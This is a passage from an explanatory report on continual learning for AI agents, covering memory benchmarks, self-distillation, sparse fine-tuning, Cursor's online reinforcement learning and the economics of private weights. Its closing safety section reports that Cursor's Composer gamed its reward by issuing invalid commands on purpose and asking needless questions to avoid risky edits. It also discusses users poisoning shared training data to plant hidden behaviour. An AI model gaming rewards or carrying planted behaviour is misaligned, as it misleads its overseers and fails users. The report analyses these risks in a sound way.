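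Qin and colleagues also tested whether the content of the notes mattered. They started an agent fresh on each problem in a series about energy systems. The only notes it could receive were "insight cards," summaries that agents had written about earlier experiments. Some runs got cards from the same series, some got cards from an unrelated series, and some got none. Compared with unrelated cards, relevant ones improved the first solutions of three models by 2.6 to 5.9 points, but made those models slower to find good solutions overall. Relevant cards had the opposite effects on Sonnet 4.6, making its first solutions worse but helping it find good ones faster. For both Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4, unrelated cards improved the final result about as much as relevant ones did. Some of the benefit may come from general advice, such as checking a solution before submitting it, rather than from knowledge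 of earlier problems.

Most of these comparisons rest on a single pair of runs. The researchers repeated the full comparison only for GPT-5.6 Sol, which they ran three times, and its gain in finding good solutions early varied by up to 7.14 points. They call this variation small, but the average gain on that measure was only 6.1 points for GPT-5.6 Sol, 7.5 for Opus 5 and 3.0 for GPT-5.4. The gains of about 21 points for Kimi K3 and Sonnet 4.6 are much more convincing. All five gains were positive, which is somewhat reassuring.

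### An exam without a control run

The most realistic tasks are in *Continual Learning Exam*, which has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles, each with five levels. In one task, the agent works for a team whose chip contains an outdated processor core. It has to find out which bug fixes affect the chip, diagnose a faulty counter, adapt the fixes to the old core, get the result through a security review, and write a notice for customers. Each level draws on findings from earlier ones. A submission passes only if it meets every item on a checklist averaging about 27 items.

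The best of 17 combinations of model and harness, Claude Code with Opus 5, cleared 47.7% of the levels and finished all five levels in 28 of the 120 tasks, even though it could revise a failed submission once after feedback. The work is hard for current agents, but these scores don't measure how much the agents learned from it. The agents kept their memory from task to task, and there was no run with the memory wiped to compare against. The exam's creators acknowledge that measuring the value of retained knowledge would take a separate comparison of this kind.

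The scoring makes the result harder to interpret, because an agent that fails a level cannot attempt the later ones and they all count as failed. Imagine an agent that learns nothing and has a 70% chance of passing any level it reaches. The share of levels it would clear is:

(0.7 + 0.7² + 0.7³ + 0.7⁴ + 0.7⁵) ÷ 5 ≈ 39%

Opus 5 passed 86% of the first levels and 66% to 85% of the levels it unlocked at each later stage. These rates do not measure learning either, because later levels have longer checklists and an agent reaches them only in tasks that have gone well so far.

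The exam does show that the harness affects performance. When revision was allowed, the same six models cleared an average of 28.2% of levels with a harness called Hermes-Agent and 16.8% with one called OpenClaw. The difference could come from better memory or from better tools for handling files and applications.

Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) argue in *AGENTCL* that existing benchmarks do not test continual learning in agents rigorously. They build series of tasks designed so that earlier solutions, evidence or procedures can be reused, and compare them with ordinary series that don't guarantee this. If memory helps only when there is something to reuse, the agent is probably drawing on its experience. If memory helps equally in both kinds of series, the benefit may come from general advice, as it may have with the unrelated insight cards.

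### Short jobs and fixed weights

All of these experiments cover much less experience than a person gets in a job. The series in Asawa's benchmark have between 12 and 120 items, those in Qin's have three to five half-hour problems, and the board game takes ten rounds. *ContinualSkillBench* uses 100 linked subtasks in each of five fields, and finds that working through them in order generally helps, though how much varies widely by model and field. *SCLATE* can simulate days or weeks of work on an artificial clock. Over months, an agent's full history would no longer fit in its context window, so the simple method that did best in Asawa's tests would no longer work. The agent would then depend on summaries, notes and retrieval, which is where many of the failures occurred.

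Much of what the agents had to learn was also easy to write down, such as the meaning of a column, the habits of a poker player or the location of a file. None of these experiments tested anything like the feel for an audience that Patel's editors had developed. They also kept the model's weights fixed. Asawa thinks it is better to design models to keep updating their weights after release, but no such system has yet been tested on his benchmark.

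## Training the model on its experience

Training a model's weights on its experience risks catastrophic forgetting and usually takes far more examples than one workplace can supply. Researchers have reduced both problems in small models, and at least one company already trains its products on what users do with them.

### Self-distillation

A model often does a task better when its context includes a worked example. *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning* (Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a training method. On requests to use software tools, the model chose the right command 42% of the time unaided, and 100% of the time with an expert's answer to the same request in its context. The expert's answer contained the right command, so the model could have got a perfect score by copying it. But the researchers read 50 of the model's answers and found sound reasoning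 in all of them, so it was not just copying.

In self-distillation, the model with the expert's answer in its context acts as the teacher, and the same model without it is the student. The student first writes its own answer. Both versions then calculate how probable each token of that answer is, and training changes the student's weights to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's. The quantity that training reduces is:

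L(θ) = D_KL( π_θ(· | x) ‖ π(· | x, c) ) = E[ log π_θ(y | x) − log π(y | x, c) ]

Here x is the task, c is the expert's demonstration, and y is an answer the student generates. The student gives y the probability π_θ(y | x), and the teacher gives it π(y | x, c). D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are and is zero when they match. E is the average over the student's answers.

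Suppose the model is cleaning up the interview in which the guest's team "scaled the data first." The student gives the word "prioritized" a probability of 30%. The teacher has the editor's version in its context and gives the word only 3%. The word adds log(0.30 ÷ 0.03) ≈ 2.3 to the gap, so training makes the student less likely to write it. (In practice, Shenfeld and colleagues got better results by measuring the divergence in the opposite direction, from teacher to student.)

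The method should cause less forgetting than imitation because the student practices on text it would have written anyway, so its weights need to change less. Imitation also trains the student to reproduce the expert's wording, including parts that have nothing to do with the skill. *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, Stephanie Chan's 2026 talk at the ICML machine-learning conference, tests the related hypothesis that a model can confine weight changes to what a task needs if it can tell from its context which task it is doing.

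Shenfeld and colleagues worked mainly with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an openly available model with 7 billion weights. Before training, it averaged 65.5 on six tests of abilities it already had, such as general knowledge and programming. The table compares self-distillation with imitation of the same demonstrations.

| New skill | Score before training | After imitation | After self-distillation | Earlier abilities after imitation | Earlier abilities after self-distillation |
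|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Using software tools | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

Self-distillation taught every skill better than imitation did and lowered the average score for earlier abilities by at most one point, though one ability declined more. After the chemistry training, the model's score for following exact instructions fell from 74.3 to 66.8 with self-distillation and to 35.3 with imitation. When the researchers trained one model on all three skills in turn, self-distillation preserved the earlier skills, but with imitation the model lost much of each skill as soon as training moved to the next.

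The model also learned about natural disasters that happened after its original training. It answered 89% of questions with every detail correct, compared with 80% after imitation and 9% after training on the articles alone. A model with fixed weights and the right article in its context scored 91%. So for facts like these, training worked about as well as a memory system with perfect retrieval, which real systems don't have.

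Larger models benefited more from self-distillation. On the chemistry questions, it did worse than imitation with 3 billion weights, but 4 points better with 7 billion and 7 points better with 14 billion. That is encouraging for much larger commercial models, but the experiment was still very different from a job. The model learned three skills in a fixed order, whereas a job involves months of mixed work. The medical training also used about 20,000 examples, while an employer might supply a few hundred corrections. The method therefore does little to close the gap in sample efficiency that Greenblatt expects to shrink.

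It also needs an expert's answer for every example. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes a variant in which the teacher sees feedback, such as error messages, instead of the correct answer. This would suit many jobs better, since an agent at work gets plenty of error messages but few expert answers.

### Sparse memory fine-tuning

Another way to limit forgetting is to change very few weights. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one layer in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a table of a million memory slots. Each slot holds weights, and the model uses only about a hundred slots for each token. When new material arrives, the program counts how often the model uses each slot on it and gives every slot a score:

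score = (the slot's share of all lookups on the new material) × log[ (B + 1) ÷ (b + 1) ]

B is the number of batches in a sample of ordinary text, and b is the number of those batches in which the model uses the slot. Lin and colleagues used 1,000 batches. If the model uses a slot in all of them, the logarithm is log(1,001 ÷ 1,001) = 0, and the slot stays as it is, however much the model uses it on the new material. If the model uses a slot in only nine batches, the logarithm is about 4.6. Training then changes the highest-scoring slots, 500 in the main experiment, and leaves everything else frozen.

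In that experiment, the model learned 1,000 trivia facts one after another, each from a batch of 64 paraphrases. The researchers then tested it on other general-knowledge questions. Its score fell by 89% after fine-tuning all the weights, by 71% after training with a low-rank adapter (a small set of extra weights added to a frozen model), and by 11% after sparse fine-tuning. The sparse method learned the new facts at least as well as the others.

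Part of the difference comes from the optimizer, the rule that turns errors into weight changes. Lin and colleagues chose the best optimizer for each method, and the sparse method forgot least with a simpler one than the other two used. But it also forgot less than the other two when all three used the same optimizer.

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that single facts are also what external memory handles best. They are more interested in skills such as programming, where it is hard to know which note to retrieve, but they had not tested any such skills. Their method also required a model with memory slots built in from the start. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds the slots to pre-trained models. It again finds little forgetting, whereas fine-tuning all the weights badly damaged mathematical reasoning.

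### From written rules to weights

Patel could not get a model to retain feedback given in plain language. *SIEVE* (Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia, 2026) tests something similar, training written rules into a model's weights. The method, Sieve, needs only the rules and three example questions from the user.

In one test, the model calculates the price of a shopping cart under 30 discount rules, such as 15% off for senior citizens who spend at least $50. Sieve splits the text into separate rules, picks sets of rules that could apply together, and has a model invent a customer for each set. The model checks which of the 30 rules actually apply to that customer and answers with only those rules in its context. Sieve then trains the model to give the same answers with no rules in its context.

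The model, from the Qwen3 family, had 8 billion weights. Trained on only the three example questions, it got 3% of prices right. Training on about 8,000 invented questions, with all 30 rules in context for every answer, raised this to 30%, and removing the irrelevant rules raised it to 36%. That is too inaccurate for a shop to use, but it is better than the same model did when simply given all the rules, so the training did more than save space in the context.

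The method depends on a model that can already use the rules. Llama 3.1 8B got 4.5% of prices right with the rules in its context, and training lowered this to 3.4%. Longer material was also harder to learn. After training on a 50,000-token grammar book for Kalamang, a language with very few written sources, the Qwen model translated better than it had with no help, but worse than with the book in its context.

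Sieve shows that a model can write its own training examples, so a user does not need to supply thousands of them to change its weights. This approach would work for a rule like "keep the speaker's own wording," but not for knowledge that nobody has written down. The experiments train the model on one body of rules at a time and measure only the new skill, whereas an employer's corrections arrive over months and sometimes contradict each other.

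*End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) describes a model that keeps training as it reads, compressing the text into its weights. This makes it 2.7 times faster than a standard transformer on 128,000 tokens. There are no results for these methods on Continual Learning Bench, so there is no direct comparison with notes or plain history.

### Products that train on use

Cursor, a company that makes an AI code editor, has trained its models on live use for longer than most. Its Tab model suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is:

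0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

The model therefore learns to make a suggestion only when it has at least a 25% chance of being right. Cursor needed 1.5 to 2 hours to release each new version and collect the data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01, users accepted about as many suggestions as before. The main improvement was fewer interruptions from bad suggestions.

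Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, its programming agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns users' reactions into rewards, adjusts all the model's weights, and tests the result before release. In comparisons between randomly assigned groups of users, the retrained agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, and its users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

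These gains are small, though they come on top of a model that Cursor had already trained heavily in simulated environments. They also depend on scale. Jackson and colleagues say the feedback is so noisy that each update needs a lot of it, and a single team could not produce billions of tokens every few hours. Composer therefore learns what helps the average user. A company with unusual coding conventions may get a slightly better agent, but the agent won't know those conventions. Cursor says it is exploring versions for particular organizations.

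ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, offers a model called Doubao-Seed-Evolving for programming and agents. Huanqiu, a Chinese news site, reported in June 2026 that ByteDance planned to update it two to four times a month. Yang Liang (2026) reports in *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* that ByteDance uses feedback from users and developers to decide what to improve in Seed 2.1, a related series. This may just be ordinary training with more frequent releases. Like Composer, Seed-Evolving is a shared model, and a customer's corrections do not stay with that customer.

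### The cost of private weights

A model that learned a single workplace would need weights of its own, and a low-rank adapter is the cheapest form. Much of a language model consists of large tables of weights called matrices. The adapter leaves a matrix W frozen and adds the product of two thin ones:

W′ = W + BA

If W is 4,096 by 4,096 and the adapter has rank 16, B is 4,096 by 16 and A is 16 by 4,096. The adapter then has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers, which is 1/128 of the about 16.8 million in W. A provider can keep one copy of W for all its customers and store only a separate B and A for each.

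However, an adapter may not hold enough knowledge. Asawa, Dimakis and Zaharia got worse results with adapters than with training all the weights, and in Lin's experiment adapters caused much more forgetting than sparse fine-tuning. Neither study tested how much of a company's working knowledge an adapter can store, which heavily affects the price of learning on the job.

If adapters are too small, each customer needs a full private copy of the model. In *8 Predictions for the Era of Continual Learning* (August 2026), Patel explains why this would favor large organizations. A chip has to read the model's weights from memory for every new token, but one reading can serve thousands of texts at once. Patel estimates that DeepSeek V3, a large open model, runs efficiently only when writing more than 2,400 texts at once. A firm would need 240 employees to reach that number if each kept ten agents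 constantly busy. Someone using a private copy alone might pay a hundred times as much for computing, so a small podcast would be among the last to benefit.

Private weights would also make it harder to change suppliers. A programmer can now start a project with one company's model and finish it with another's, but once a model has learned a workplace, Patel says, replacing it would be like firing an employee with months of experience. He expects AI companies to charge more as a result, to subsidize customers who allow training on their work, and perhaps to deny their best models to those who refuse. Notes kept in external memory are easier to move to another company's model, which gives customers a reason to prefer them even if training works somewhat better.

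Patel also argues that the company with the best model would get the most useful feedback and pull further ahead, whereas in December he had expected rivals to catch up quickly. A company that kept a strong model in-house would then miss out on feedback. He notes that Anthropic used its Mythos model internally from February 2026 and released it to the public only in June, which would have meant four months without learning from customers. Cursor's gains of two or three percent are too small so far to produce a runaway lead, but its feedback came mostly from short interactions, and a model may learn more from longer jobs.

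### Safety when the weights keep changing

Many proposals for regulating AI rely on testing a model after training and before release. Patel points out that such tests mean less if the model changes every day, so he thinks it would be a mistake to write safety rules into law now. If governments want to evaluate AI companies, he suggests monthly or quarterly inspections instead.

Cursor already tests every new version before release, so frequent updates do not rule out checks. But Cursor's tests measure whether the model has become less useful as a programmer, which an automatic test can do in a few hours. Finding out whether a model can help with a cyberattack may take much longer. At one update every five hours, 144 versions could come out between two monthly inspections. Inspectors would probably have to examine the training process and its automatic checks, and test only a sample of the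 versions. Patel has a good argument against rules tied to a single release date, but a law can also require repeated checks.

Alignment, the work of making a model behave as its developers intend, has a similar problem. Chan says many methods for evaluating and aligning AI assume a single model that does not change. Patel knows of little research on how to keep a model's character stable through constant updates. He compares the task to raising children, who go out and learn new things while their parents hope the values they taught them will last.

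In Shenfeld's study, imitation training on harmless chemistry questions cut the model's score for following instructions by more than half. The test covers simple instructions, such as how to format an answer, and does not measure safety. But developers also rely on instructions to keep models within limits, so a large loss of this kind could matter for safety. Self-distillation prevented most of the loss, which suggests that better training methods can help with safety as well as forgetting.

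Composer learned two ways to cheat its reward. Cursor at first threw out examples in which the agent issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to issue one deliberately when it was likely to fail at a task, which let it avoid a penalty. Later it began asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits, because it could not lose points for code it had not written. Cursor noticed both and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that this kind of cheating is harder to get away with among real users than in a simulation. That is plausible for broken code, which users notice, but less so for behavior that users like or cannot see.

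Users could also cause harm on purpose. Patel asks how a developer that combines lessons from many customers would stop one of them from planting a hidden instruction or a malicious tendency in the shared model. Researchers have shown that poisoned training data can give a model hidden behavior that ordinary safety checks miss. Separate weights for each customer would confine the damage to the customer whose data caused it. But the models would become more different as they learned from different work, so a safety test of one would be weaker evidence about the others.
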